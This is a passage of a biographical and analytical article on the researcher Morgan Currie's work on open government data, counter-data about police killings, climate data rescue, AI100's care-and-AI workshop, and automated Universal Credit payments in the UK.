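# Morgan Currie: career and research from UCLA to the University of Edinburgh

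## Training at UCLA and Stanford, 2010 to 2018

Morgan Currie is a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, specialising in data and society, and belongs to its Science, Technology and Innovation Studies group. Currie studies what happens when governments turn their work into data and automate it, and how citizens can contest the results. Currie began this research in Los Angeles, studying the city's first attempts to publish its records online, and turned to British welfare after moving to Edinburgh in 2018.

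Currie trained in information studies, a field with roots in librarianship and archives that examines how people and institutions create, organise, keep and use records. Currie's work also draws on science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make, use and govern science and technology. Scholars in this tradition ask who designed the form used to collect a dataset, who chose the categories and which cases the compilers left out. Open government data are records that a government agency publishes in machine-readable form for anyone to reuse, such as a downloadable table of city salaries or a live feed of bus times. Datafication means turning activities or records into data that machines can count, compare and process. On the University of Edinburgh's *Morgan Currie* page, Currie connects datafication to automation: once a city holds administrative information as data, software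 can act on it, and it becomes harder to say who is accountable to the public for the outcome.

### Degrees and early papers

Currie earned a first degree in philosophy at Smith College in Massachusetts in 2003 and a master's in new media at the University of Amsterdam in 2010. Currie's teachers in Amsterdam were in the same academic circles as several scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), including Johanna Drucker, Christopher Kelty and Leah Lievrouw. Currie had already read their work in class, according to the UCLA School of Education & Information Studies' *Morgan Currie* profile, and went to study with them. Currie earned a Master of Library and Information Science there in 2013 and a doctorate in information studies, under Drucker, in 2016. The University of Edinburgh dates the library degree to 2016 and the doctorate to 2017, and GOOD's *Morgan Currie* page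 gives 2014 and 2016, but Currie's dissertation, *The Data-fication of Openness* (2016), and UCLA's pages are better evidence.

Apart from the dissertation, Currie wrote "Seven dimensions of contemporary participation disentangled" (2014) with Kelty and six other colleagues, which divided the loose idea of participation into seven dimensions. Currie also published two articles with Bradley Fidler, in 2015 and 2016, on maps of the ARPANET, the US military-funded computer network that came before the internet. In these articles, they examined how the contractor BBN produced the maps and how historians should interpret them. Currie returned to both subjects in the dissertation, asking who takes part in government data and what the official picture leaves out.

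### Open data in Los Angeles

The idea for the dissertation came in 2012, when Currie was planning trips to campus on a phone that showed live bus schedules from Metro, the Los Angeles transit agency, and wondered how the agency's data had reached the phone. It got there partly because Bibiana McHugh, a transit manager in Portland, Oregon, had approached Google in 2005 about adding public transport to its maps. Their work produced a file format that let any city share its timetables with outside developers.

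Los Angeles had no open data policy at that point. In October 2013 the city's new Controller, Ron Galperin, launched a website listing city salaries, revenue and spending. Two months later Mayor Eric Garcetti ordered every city department to publish at least one dataset of public relevance on a new city-wide portal, due the following year. Garcetti presented the portal as part of a plan to bring city government closer to the technology industry.

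Currie followed the policy from 2013 to 2016, interviewing staff in nine departments and interning in two of them, Building and Safety and Cultural Affairs, to see what labour it took to produce and maintain electronic records. Currie also went to civic hackathons, where volunteers build websites and phone apps from public data. The historical research drew on statutes, hearings and letters.

Much of the argument rests on that history. In 1953 the lawyer Harold Cross, writing for American newspaper editors, showed that neither press nor public had an enforceable right to inspect most records of the federal executive. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 created that right, and campaigners used it against government and industry. Ralph Nader's Center for the Study of Responsive Law sent law students to seek agency files that would expose collusion between regulators and the industries they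 regulated. During the 1980s the dispute moved to computerised databases, which the Reagan administration and commercial vendors wanted to sell under licence. In the 1990s the activist Carl Malamud campaigned to open up EDGAR, the US financial regulator's database of company filings, and transparency campaigners began to argue that open records would also be good for business. In 2013 President Obama issued an order on machine-readable government information, praising openness both for strengthening democracy and for fuelling entrepreneurship and creating jobs.

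In Currie's account, releasing records through data portals removes the conflict involved in Freedom of Information (FOI) requests. A person who makes an FOI request, a legal request for information that a public body holds, names the document, and the agency must produce it or give a lawful reason for refusing. With a data portal, the agency chooses what to release. Currie found that in Los Angeles this choice often had little to do with public benefit. The Bureau of Engineering could publish its records readily because it already kept them in sophisticated systems, which it had because the records earned the city money. Cultural Affairs and Transportation had no such systems, and what they released depended more on the limits of their technology than on any judgement of public need. Staff also came to value records more for how well they could circulate and less as evidence of what the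 city had done.

About 500 people came to the first Hack for LA hackathon in 2013, and city officials often asked programmers at such events for help with public information services. Currie describes this as a new kind of participation, since citizens normally have no part in designing those services, but says the volunteers mostly extended the administration's aims and seldom questioned them. The hackathons also produced little software. It took until the end of 2016 for anyone in Los Angeles to make a working civic app with the city's data.

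Interviews and internships inside city offices provide good evidence of how departments chose what to publish. They provide weaker evidence for the larger claim that collaboration had replaced struggle, because people could still use freedom of information law alongside the portals. Currie warned that, because the subject was so new, some conclusions might prove unfounded within a few years.

The last chapter is about people who did use data in political conflicts, and it contains the distinction that lasted longest in Currie's later writing, between deliberative data and agonistic data practices. Groups collect deliberative data to reach agreement with officials. In 2009, for example, the Los Angeles County Bike Coalition put more than 100 volunteers on street corners, counted 14,222 cyclists and 62,275 pedestrians by a recognised national method, and got cyclists into the city's transport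 planning. An agonistic data practice uses data to press a political conflict instead of seeking a consensus on the facts. The term comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that power struggles are a permanent part of democracy and that apparent consensus tends to hide them.

Currie's example is the Bus Riders Union, which accused Metro of favouring rail passengers over bus passengers, most of whom were people of color. The two sides disagreed partly over how many passengers make a bus full. Metro allowed 1.3 passengers per seat, which put buses in 2010 almost 14 percent ahead of light rail and almost 3 percent behind heavy rail. The union preferred 1.2, the limit from an earlier court settlement, which put buses ahead of both, by 23 and 5 percent respectively. Metro never accepted the union's calculation. In 2012, though, federal officials found Metro in breach of civil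 rights requirements, after a review that the union's complaints had helped to prompt. A count that one agency rejected could therefore still influence another, so the two kinds of data are less distinct in practice than in the theory.

### Counting police killings

The chapter's other main case came from a project that Currie ran with fellow students. In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black eighteen-year-old. The protests that followed drew attention to the fact that nobody knew how many people the police killed in the United States each year. In *The Police Officer Involved Homicides Database Project*, Currie, Paris and colleagues (2015) looked for the figures for Los Angeles County and found seven relevant databases: five from government, one from the *Los Angeles Times* and one from Fatal Encounters, a volunteer project. They could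 not merge the databases because each used its own codes. The team also sent FOI requests to local and regional police agencies, but the researchers recall in the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Bad Data* that none replied.

On 14 February 2015 they opened the material to the public at a hackathon at UCLA. About 50 students and community members came, according to the Daily Bruin's *‘Hackathon on Police Brutality Data’ shows inconsistency in reports* (2015). Among them was Kim McGill of the Youth Justice Coalition, a local group concerned with race and incarceration, who brought the coalition's own report on police homicides. One team compared databases, another searched Facebook and Twitter for deaths missing from the records, and a third worked on ways to display the data.

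The study that came out of this, by Currie, Paris and colleagues (2016), in *The conundrum of police officer-involved homicides*, examined four datasets. Each had a different idea of what it was counting:

- The FBI's Supplementary Homicide Report relies on forms that police agencies fill in voluntarily, and it covers only killings that the authorities deem justified.
- The National Vital Statistics System uses death certificates. It records a police killing only if the coroner happens to write that an officer was involved, which the form's instructions do not explicitly ask for. Earlier researchers had found that it missed as many as 51 percent of cases.
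- The *Los Angeles Times* Homicide Report checks police reports against the coroner's and sometimes adds the paper's own reporting.
- The Youth Justice Coalition's report, for 2007 to 2014, adds interviews with relatives, witnesses and neighbours, some of whom contradicted the police account.

For 2012 the FBI file had 33 deaths in the county and the newspaper's data had 38, but the two lists differed by more than those totals suggest. Currie reports in the dissertation that when the hackathon team compared them case by case, 11 deaths in the FBI file had no match in the newspaper's data, 18 in the newspaper's data had no match in the FBI file, and only 23 agreed in every detail. These numbers are best treated as approximate, because they came from a single afternoon's work and do not quite add up (23 and 11 make 34, not 33). Some of the unmatched deaths may also be the same person recorded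 differently, since the team found five near matches in which the age was a year off or the death was placed in an adjoining neighbourhood. Even on a generous reading, a researcher who relied on either list alone would have had the wrong details for many of the deaths, or the wrong set of deaths. No dataset recorded how many officers fired or how many shots.

Currie and colleagues called the hackathon a "counter data action", after the geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher. Counter-data are data that citizens or activists collect to challenge official data or fill gaps in them. Currie and colleagues concluded that a community that works on such data itself can challenge the dominant account and support campaigns to hold officials responsible. They did not present the community's count as the true one. In their essay for the Society for Cultural Anthropology, they described data as a starting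 point for questions and reported that people who had lived with police violence objected to needing statistics to back up their own stories. Some participants also worried that officials could repurpose data gathered for accountability.

Currie and her co-authors treat every count as an interpretation and a tool of persuasion, which is in tension with their complaint against the FBI file, since that complaint has force because real people died and the file omits them. Later work supports the factual part of their case. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Police Homicides in the United States* compared federal figures with those of Fatal Encounters and found that the federal count is too low both because some departments do not report at all and because those that do report leave incidents out. The students' letters had gone unanswered, but after California passed its Right to Know Act in 2018, journalists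 and data scientists obtained records from nearly 700 law enforcement agencies, according to *Teach In on Data for Police Accountability*, a January 2026 notice from HRDAG, a human rights statistics group. This older, adversarial form of openness supports Currie's view that a portal is no substitute for a right to demand records.

### Copying climate data after the 2016 election

After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2016, many of the activists who had set out to contest official police numbers began trying to protect official data from the government that owned it. Researchers in the United States and Canada feared that the new administration would take climate research out of public reach, so they founded the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI). Between December 2016 and June 2017, volunteers copied federal material at more than 30 "DataRescue" events. Currie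 and Paris hosted one of the events and wrote about the effort in *Back-ups for the future* (2018).

The volunteers first directed the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, to the sites of agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Its software copies government pages automatically whenever the presidency changes hands, but it failed on many databases and interactive pages, so volunteers extracted those by other means. For each dataset they generated a checksum, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. They then packaged the data with a record of its origin and everyone who had handled it, and published it on an independent website. They documented custody carefully because a copy of a climate record is of little use in an argument if opponents can say that activists tampered with it.

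Currie and Paris saw the copying as a political act in itself, because it moved custody of the evidence out of the government's hands. They also reported that EDGI had not yet found any of the feared dataset deletions, although information on climate change was disappearing from agency web pages. Currie contributed to the report on those changes, *Changing the Digital Climate* (Rinberg, Anjur-Dietrich and colleagues, 2018). It is harder to call the rescue an overreaction now than it was in 2018, because during Trump's second term EDGI and its partners have reported what the National Security Archive's *Disappearing Data Part II* (2025) calls "massive data losses". The copies from 2017 may not fill the new gaps, because they have been going out of date since they were made.

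*What difference do data make?* (Currie, Paris and Donovan, 2019) compared how three such groups manage their data from day to day: EDGI, Fatal Encounters and a project in Kosovo whose members measured air pollution that their government would not discuss. Fatal Encounters had the most centralised structure, with its founder, the journalist Brian Burghart, vetting every entry, but it was the easiest to join because anyone could fill in a Google form. EDGI built its own open-source software to stay independent of large companies, but volunteers needed training or library experience for parts of the work, so control over the tools made the group somewhat less open to newcomers. The comparison rests mainly on an interview with one member of each group, so it identifies this trade-off better than it measures it. EDGI's example also persuaded Currie and her co-authors that publishing open data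 can be a form of activism too, a conclusion that softens the dissertation's position.

### The Stanford fellowship

After leaving UCLA and lecturing at Woodbury University in California, Currie won a postdoctoral fellowship in 2017 at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, which Lucy Bernholz and Rob Reich had founded to study how civil society can use digital resources for public benefit. Currie's project there was on "public-private data hybrids" and continued a theme from the dissertation, the private use of public records. The Stanford PACS's *Morgan Currie* page defines these hybrids as bodies of information that blur the line between public and private spheres, and between private enterprise and the wider social good.

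Currie gave the UCLA School of Education & Information Studies several examples of companies using public data. Google Maps runs on public transit data, and the navigation app Waze uses street closure data from city governments. In predictive policing, a company's proprietary software uses public arrest records to mark "hot spots", which help determine where officers patrol. Companies have long made money from public data, as Currie acknowledged, citing the weather industry, but large internet firms had brought a new level of interest. The worry was that people who wanted to use public data would end up only as consumers of the platforms that had absorbed it.

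## Edinburgh, data justice and the AI100 panel, 2018 to 2022

The University of Edinburgh appointed Currie lecturer in Data and Society in March 2018. Edinburgh has been a centre for STS since the 1970s, when the sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor argued there that accepted scientific beliefs need a social explanation as much as rejected ones do. Currie is now a Senior Lecturer and teaches courses on datafication and democracy, technologies of civic participation, and the ethics of AI and data.

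In the first years at Edinburgh, Currie kept writing about Los Angeles but was more doubtful about what activists can achieve with data. Roderic Crooks of the University of California, Irvine, who had worked with Currie on the 2014 participation paper, co-wrote both main articles.

### Why better data may not be enough

In February 2020 a research team interviewed a 21-year-old community organiser in South Los Angeles, whom they call Manuela. Part of Manuela's job was to read police reports and court transcripts and enter the details in a database of people killed by the police. The database had brought her organisation much press attention, but she had mixed feelings. The work could traumatise people who already lived with police violence. Outside groups, including university researchers, used the data without helping to pay for its upkeep, and they often left out the names of the dead.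 She told the interviewers that "numbers and stories together are closer to the truth."

Crooks and Currie open *Numbers will not save us* (2021) with this interview and argue that data puts such organisations in a double bind. Figures make a grievance visible and give it some official standing, but the people who suffer the harm have to document it. Often they already know about the harm, and so does the state, whose own statistics record who is poor, ill or in prison. A demand for more evidence then diverts a small organisation from campaigning to clerical work.

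Data projects may also benefit other people more than the communities they are meant to help. Crooks and Currie cite Heeks and Shekhar's comparison of four projects in Kenya, India and Indonesia, in which poor residents helped map their neighbourhoods so that governments and charities would notice them. Some residents earned money or learned skills, but charity staff and data professionals gained more because they had the means to use the maps. The projects widened the inequality their organisers had set out to reduce. Activists who work with data also usually depend on commercial platforms, and some of the companies that own these platforms support police surveillance.

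Crooks and Currie also think that campaigners who gather data to persuade officials are often wrong to assume that the officials would act differently if they knew more. In their view, governments frequently pursue policies that serve no reasoned idea of the public interest and that harm minorities or perceived enemies, and more accurate data gives such a government no reason to stop.

They trace the assumption to deliberative democracy, a tradition they associate with the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls. Its ideal is that citizens put aside their own interests, listen to one another and reason their way to a solution everyone can accept. Statistics fit this ideal because they seem to offer a neutral starting point. According to agonism, the rival view that Currie had taken from Chantal Mouffe in the dissertation, there is no neutral starting point. Somebody has to decide which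 arguments count as reasonable, and powerful people have the most influence over that decision, so a consensus tends to reflect their interests even when everyone took part. Mouffe also holds that people enter politics as an "us" opposed to a "them", and that passion draws them in more than reasoning does.

Crooks and Currie conclude that activists should use data to stir feeling and tell stories, both to rally their own side and to put pressure on an adversary. The Occupy movement's slogan "We are the 99 percent" uses a statistic to show listeners which side they are on. Activists have projected climate countdown clocks onto buildings in cities including Montreal and Edinburgh, and passers-by may find the ticking more frightening than the number. According to the entry for James Davis in the Youth Justice Coalition's report on police killings, an officer shot him once in the back, and several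 witnesses said he had dropped a gun and surrendered.

An obvious objection is that reform campaigns need facts that both sides accept. One case that Crooks and Currie describe seems to support it. An alliance of housing activists in Mumbai carries out its own censuses of informal settlements and uses the results to negotiate with officials. Crooks and Currie call this consensus-based approach increasingly ill-advised, but they do not show that it failed in Mumbai. Their preferred examples depend on facts too. The Occupy slogan would have had little force if wealth were evenly spread, and the countdown clocks depend on climate science for their authority. Crooks and Currie even count statistical evidence in discrimination lawsuits as agonistic in a broad sense, because it can compel officials to act, but it can do so only if a judge believes it.

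The objection is therefore partly right. Campaigners don't need their adversary to agree with them. Metro rejected the Bus Riders Union's method of counting crowded buses, but federal officials later found against the agency. Campaigners still need a body with authority over the adversary, such as a court, regulator or legislature, to accept enough of their case to act on it. Where no such body will listen, Crooks and Currie's argument for using data to build a movement instead is stronger.

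Agonistic politics is also open to every side, and Crooks and Currie acknowledge in a note that right-wing populists practise an extreme form of it. Alison Powell explored the limits of their idea in a paper whose abstract appears on The Living Library. She spent two years studying a private Facebook group that presented itself as a supportive space for working-class critics of low-traffic neighbourhoods, schemes that keep through traffic off residential streets. Hostility between the two sides led people to associate data with an elite that excluded them. The official use of data was itself a source of anger in that dispute, so better charts from either side probably would not have helped.

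Crooks and Currie wrote the article as a research agenda and left open how community organisers judge whether their data practices work. They explain convincingly why good evidence can fail to change policy, but they offer much less evidence that the agonistic alternative succeeds more often.

### Epistemic burden

Currie and four colleagues soon acknowledged that Manuela's complaint about university researchers applied to some of Currie's own work. In *Getting Ourselves Together* (Pierre, Crooks and colleagues, 2021), they re-examined the 2015 UCLA hackathon on police killings, which four of the five had organised. They used the term "epistemic burden" for the toll on people in a disadvantaged community when researchers ask them to explain or prove the injustice they face. The paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers.

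One burden on the organisers who came to the hackathon was educating outsiders. They spent their time explaining police violence to students and academics, on a campus that at least one organiser described as hostile, when they could have been working on their own campaigns.

Another is that the outsiders may not take the explanation seriously. Two of the community groups wanted to abolish the structures behind police violence, not improve police data, and they expected data-driven reform to entrench those structures. Local groups had also collected their own evidence door to door, but Pierre and colleagues concede that they gave most of their attention to the faults in official records. They had named the project after "officer-involved homicide", a term that the Los Angeles Police Department coined and that obscures who killed whom.

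The researchers published articles, won grants and became stronger candidates for academic jobs, while the organisers received nothing comparable. In March 2020 an organiser from a youth group that had attended the hackathon told two student interviewers that "academia is inherently exploitative". The organiser said that professors had obtained funding for this kind of work and had eclipsed bereaved families who had been doing it for years because it affected them directly.

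Pierre and colleagues recommend that researchers talk to community groups before designing a project, let them set its agenda, and set aside money to pay them. Researchers could also credit organisers by name or make them co-authors, and in some cases they should drop the project. For the hackathon, they suggest they could have helped the groups preserve their own collections of evidence, though they admit they never asked what help the groups wanted. The evidence is limited to the researchers' reflections on one event and a single interview about its aftermath, and nobody had yet tested whether the remedies work. But the paper corrects the hackathon team's earlier optimism about communities working on data by showing that people can take part in such a project without any control over its purpose.

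The youth group's history also bears on the argument about agreed facts. Families of people killed by the police had led the group's successful campaign to make California open reports of such killings to public records requests, and volunteers then built a database from those reports. The families did not need a complete dataset to change the law, which supports Crooks and Currie's account of political change. However, they campaigned for access to official records, so they clearly thought the facts in them mattered.

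### Mapping culture in Edinburgh

Currie's research in Edinburgh itself was more cooperative. As principal investigator of the Culture & Communities Mapping Project, Currie worked with the city council, the Edinburgh festivals and local arts organisations including LeithLate, WHALE Arts and North Edinburgh Arts. Another leading member was Melisa Miranda Correa, an architect and doctoral student in landscape architecture at the University of Edinburgh. The project studies how fairly the city shares out its cultural life, and how culture relates to geography and residents' social circumstances.

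The researchers combine cultural mapping, in which people identify the places and activities that matter to them, with geographic information systems (GIS). GIS software stores information by location and lets users lay one map over another, for example to compare where arts venues are with where poorer residents live. The project and its partners have produced printed maps, web maps, reports and datasets.

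Maps of this kind favour what cultural mappers call tangible assets, such as venues and monuments, because these have addresses. Intangible assets include memories, traditions and people's attachment to a place. Currie and Miranda Correa discussed the tension between the two in a 2021 article in *Cultural Trends*, and they published a short book on the project the same year. Manuela had faced a similar problem in Los Angeles, where the numbers in the database circulated more easily than the names and stories.

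By the standards of "Numbers will not save us", the mapping project counts as deliberative data, since the researchers made the maps with the council and the festivals whose choices affect who has access to culture. Currie was evidently willing to work with public bodies as well as against them. Cooperation may have been possible because an arts map is much less contentious than a list of police killings.

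Currie brought the urban and the activist research together in *Data Justice and the Right to the City* (2022), a volume edited with Jeremy Knox and Callum McGregor. Data justice is the study of whether the collection and use of data treat different groups fairly. The phrase "right to the city" comes from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that a city's residents should help shape it. Governments and companies increasingly run cities with data, and the book's premise is that residents who have a claim on the streets and housing also have a claim on the data systems that affect them. Currie, Paris, Pasquetto and Pierre contributed a chapter on "data burdens" that applies the idea of epistemic burden to the debate over whether to reform or abolish the police.

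### The Coding Caring workshop

During this research, Currie also took part in an international assessment of AI. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford, began in 2014 and convenes a panel about every five years to report on AI and society. The first panel reported in 2016 and concentrated on North American cities. According to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the study's standing committee responded to feedback on that report by seeking a broader range of disciplines for the next one. It invited proposals for preparatory workshops, received more than 100 and funded two.

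One was "Coding Caring", held at Stanford on 28 and 29 May 2019. Currie convened it with Fay Niker and Johannes Himmelreich, who were then at Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, and Jessica Feldman of the American University of Paris. Their subject was what they called "intimate AI", such as on-screen animated pets that keep watch over dementia patients and chatbots that help to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Stanford PACS, the centre where Currie had been a fellow, lists four main questions:

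- What idea of care and well-being do the makers of these technologies already build into them?
- Can a machine have the capacities that care requires, such as attentiveness, compassion and trustworthiness?
- Which values should guide the design of such technology, and how can designers put them into practice?
- Are there forms of care that AI is better placed to give than people are?

The conveners also wanted participants to consider who does care work and on what terms, how much personal data an attentive machine has to collect, and whether technology treats symptoms such as loneliness without addressing their social causes. Participants were to work out what care involves before proposing designs. This order matters because a group that starts with a device is likely to limit its definition of care to what the device can do.

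The participants concluded that nobody can encode care itself in technology. A machine can remind a patient to take medicine or track health information, but they thought it had little ability to show empathy. They also held that emotional support cannot be reduced to tasks with measurable outcomes. They recommended that new tools supplement the relationship between a caregiver and the person receiving care. Niker, who chaired the workshop, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led snapshot of artificial intelligence reveals challenges*, "Care is not a problem to be solved". Niker, Himmelreich and colleagues delivered the workshop's report, *Coding Caring* (2019), to AI100 that October.

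### The 2021 panel and its report

The standing committee used both workshops' findings to write the brief for its second panel, and recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, as chair. The panel's 17 members included Currie and the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor. It began work in autumn 2020, could not meet in person because of the pandemic, and published its report in September 2021. The report answers 14 questions, one from each workshop and 12 "standing questions" that later panels can answer again so that readers can follow changes over time.

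Currie had helped to organise one of the workshops, and Karen Levy of Cornell University, another panel member, had helped to organise the other. The report lists all 17 panel members as authors of the whole, so no single passage is evidence of Currie's own opinion.

The question from the Coding Caring workshop was about the main challenges and opportunities in using AI to give physical and emotional care. The panel's answer, summarised in AI100's *Workshop Questions and Responses*, follows the workshop closely. The panel said that AI should add to existing caring relationships and not replace them, because good care demands respect and dignity, which nobody knows how to write into a procedure. It also said that companion robots will not replace people who know a dementia patient well enough to make decisions for that patient's comfort.

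The panel acknowledged that some patients may prefer a machine's help with intimate bodily functions, where a human helper could compromise their privacy or dignity. This complicates the rule against replacement, since these patients want a machine to replace a person, at least for that task. The rule makes more sense for whole relationships than for individual tasks. It also rests on an ethical judgement about what care is, so a trial showing that patients felt better with a chatbot would not settle the matter for someone who holds that judgement.

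The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) describes a two-year project with people who give and receive adult social care. The project reached much the same view as the workshop, that people must decide what is valuable about care before they can say what responsible technology in care looks like. The comment warns that technology companies are already defining care themselves.

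The other workshop, "Prediction in Practice", dealt with software that public bodies use to forecast human behaviour in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. The panel's findings on this subject are closer to Currie's later research on welfare. The panel found that small differences in how officials define a prediction problem can change the resulting policy considerably, and that systems succeed most when officials fit them carefully into existing institutions and involve practitioners and the communities affected.

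AI100's *Conclusions* describe AI as having reached a point where it was urgent to think about the harm it could do. Convincing fabricated images or recordings, known as deepfakes, could mislead people. Algorithms that nobody is accountable for could discriminate against people or even injure them, and systems trained on historical data tend to reproduce old inequalities or make them worse. The panel thought that governments were not keeping up with the technology and that one-off technical fixes would not be enough. It called for social scientists to take part in decisions about the field's future, and said that researchers should not treat complete autonomy as the ultimate goal for AI systems.

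The panel wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when it could still describe AI as far short of human-like intelligence. A 12-member panel led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published a third report on 10 November 2026 (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced a talk in which Wooldridge would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why experts in the field had underestimated how far developers could get by building larger models. The earlier panel's social concerns have held up better. Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026) lists among the new report's main findings that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention and that the public has had little say in how companies and governments develop and use AI.

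## How claimants experience automated Universal Credit, 2022 to 2024

Currie's next large project was about Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. People claim it online, and software calculates it each month. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, introduced it under a 2012 law to replace six older payments. The department had to restart the programme in 2013, and by 2021 it put the implementation cost at £3.8 billion. The Institute for Government's *From disaster to completion* (2026) describes a reform about 15 years in the making. About 15 million people now rely on the benefit, according to a statement from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, in Caithness Business' *Government must increase trust in Universal Credit*.

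The Economic and Social Research Council, a public body, funded the project from January 2022 to December 2023. Currie led it with Jay Wiggan, a senior lecturer in social policy at Edinburgh. They wanted to involve claimants in designing the system. The University of Edinburgh's *Investigating the automation of social security in the UK* announced that the team would work with the DWP, Citizens Advice Edinburgh and other charities, and hold workshops where claimants could comment on the system. Designers of other automated benefits could then use the workshops as a template for their own consultations.

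### How the monthly payment works

Universal Credit counts each claimant's earnings over a monthly assessment period set by the date of their claim. Someone who applies on 25 March has periods that run from the 25th of one month to the 24th of the next. The maximum award is a standard allowance plus any extra amounts for children, rent, disability or caring.

Employers report wages to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax agency, through a data feed called Real Time Information, which the DWP reads every day. After each assessment period, the DWP's software adds up the earnings reported in that period and subtracts a fixed share of them from the maximum award. If HMRC has sent nothing, the regulations require the DWP to treat the earnings as nil. Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) report in *Universal Credit* that claimants see the result in their online account only five or six days before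 the money arrives.

The share that the software subtracts is called the taper. It was 63 percent when the Court of Appeal set out the rules in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), and it is 55 percent in 2026/27, according to PocketWise's *How Does a Pay Rise Affect Universal Credit?* Claimants who have children, or a health condition that limits their work, have a work allowance, which is the amount they can earn before the taper applies.

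The DWP had good reasons for automating the calculation. Under tax credits, an older system, claimants estimated their income and reported changes, and those who got it wrong could owe money at the end of the year. DWP's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) explains that the wage feed lets the department adjust an award every month without the claimant reporting anything or an official making a separate decision. The department also expected automation to reduce administration costs, error and fraud.

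The difficulty comes when paydays do not fit the assessment period. For example, a single tenant aged over 25 might have no work allowance and qualify for £500 a month towards rent. CPAG's *Universal credit rates* (2026) gives a standard allowance of £424.90, so the maximum award is £924.90. If the tenant takes home £800 every four weeks, there are 13 paydays in a year but only 12 assessment periods, so one period contains two wages.

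| | Period with one wage | Period with two wages |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum award | £924.90 | £924.90 |
| Earnings counted | £800.00 | £1,600.00 |
| Deduction at 55 percent | £440.00 | £880.00 |
| Universal Credit paid | £484.90 | £44.90 |

The award falls by £440. Because the DWP pays in arrears, the smaller payment arrives after the period has ended, when the tenant may already have spent the extra wage. The tenant receives £5,378.80 over the year, the same as if the employer had paid the same wages in 12 equal instalments, so the harm in this case comes entirely from the timing.

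Other claimants lose money outright. Suppose a parent gets no help with rent, has the higher work allowance of £710 given in DWP's *ADM Memo 05/26* (2026), and takes home £600 every four weeks. The software deducts nothing in the 11 monthly assessment periods with one wage, but £269.50 in the one with two. If the employer paid the same annual sum monthly, each wage would be £650 and the software would never deduct anything.

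### The payday cases

Claimants had been challenging this rule in court since 2018. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, represented three single mothers, and the law firm Leigh Day represented a fourth, Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady. All four were paid monthly, close to the boundary between assessment periods. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the employer paid early, and two salaries could fall in one period. CPAG's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* gives the example of a woman whose period began on the 30th and whose employer paid her on 30 November and 29 December 2017.

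The next period would have no salary, so the award would rise again. But claimants can't use a work allowance in a month without earnings, so the mothers lost it each time. At 2020 rates, losing a £292 allowance cost a claimant about £184. One of the women turned down a promotion because of the problem, and another felt she had to leave her job.

The DWP argued that an automated calculation for millions of people needs clear inputs, and that officials could not work out which period each wage belonged to. The High Court ruled in January 2019 that the department had misread its own regulations. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court and accepted that the regulations count wages when they arrive. It still found for the mothers, making the rare ruling that the government had acted irrationally, because no reasonable minister would have refused to solve such a specific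 problem.

The government told Parliament that many of those affected would lose nothing because their award would rise the next month, according to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debate*. That is true for people with no work allowance, but all four mothers had one.

Since November 2020, when a claimant receives two monthly wages in one assessment period, the DWP has had the power to move one of them into a different period. It estimated that the problem affected fewer than 1 percent of working claimants. The department had argued in court that it could not easily modify the software, yet by August 2021 the software was identifying these cases automatically. Hall reports in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now* that CPAG continued to hear from claimants whom the automatic check had missed, and that staff still seemed to make the adjustments by hand.

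The new power covers only people paid by calendar month. For people paid every four weeks, a tribunal has held that counting two wages in one period is lawful. CPAG also lost a related case about the benefit cap, which limits a household's total benefits but exempts people who earn enough. CPAG's *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* describes how Ms Pantellerisco, a home carer, worked 16 hours a week at the national living wage, which would have exempted her if her employer had paid monthly. Her four-weekly wage was £525.44 and the threshold was £569.23, so the cap applied in 11 periods out of 12. She won in the High Court in 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2021, holding that an exception for pay cycles would undermine the principle of counting what claimants actually receive each month. In August 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

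In *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, Griffiths asks whether the "digital tail" is wagging the "policy dog". The two cases suggest it is, though only partly. The DWP changed the software once a court required it to, but the judges would not require a change that affected the monthly assessment period itself.

### What claimants told the researchers

Currie's team was therefore interviewing people when it was already settled law that four-weekly pay would go on causing these swings. Bennett, Currie and Podoletz drew on interviews with 44 claimants in Scotland. Eight took part in Navigating Digital Welfare, a related project in two poor neighbourhoods of Edinburgh, and 36 in the project that Currie led. The researchers interviewed 11 of the 36 once and followed the other 25 for six to twelve months, with regular updates by text or phone and a final interview. They recruited people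 through food banks, community centres and other charities. Twenty of the 44 had disabilities.

The study is about administrative burden, meaning the difficulties people face in dealing with a public service, such as lost time, expense and distress. An influential 2015 paper by Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided these into the burdens of learning about a service, the burdens of complying with its rules, and psychological burdens. Baekgaard and Tankink pointed out in 2022 that these can be impossible to separate in practice, since a claimant may be learning how to comply. Bennett and colleagues therefore classified burdens as temporal, financial or emotional, according to what the claimant lost. Their financial category includes debt and lost income, which the earlier scheme had left out.

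Fiona (the names are pseudonyms) was paid every four weeks, like the tenant in the illustration. She did not know when two wages would fall in one period, or that she would have to cover her own rent when they did. When she asked the DWP, staff told her to look at her online journal, which she had already said she did not understand. She borrowed money, went to food banks and ended up owing her housing provider £600.

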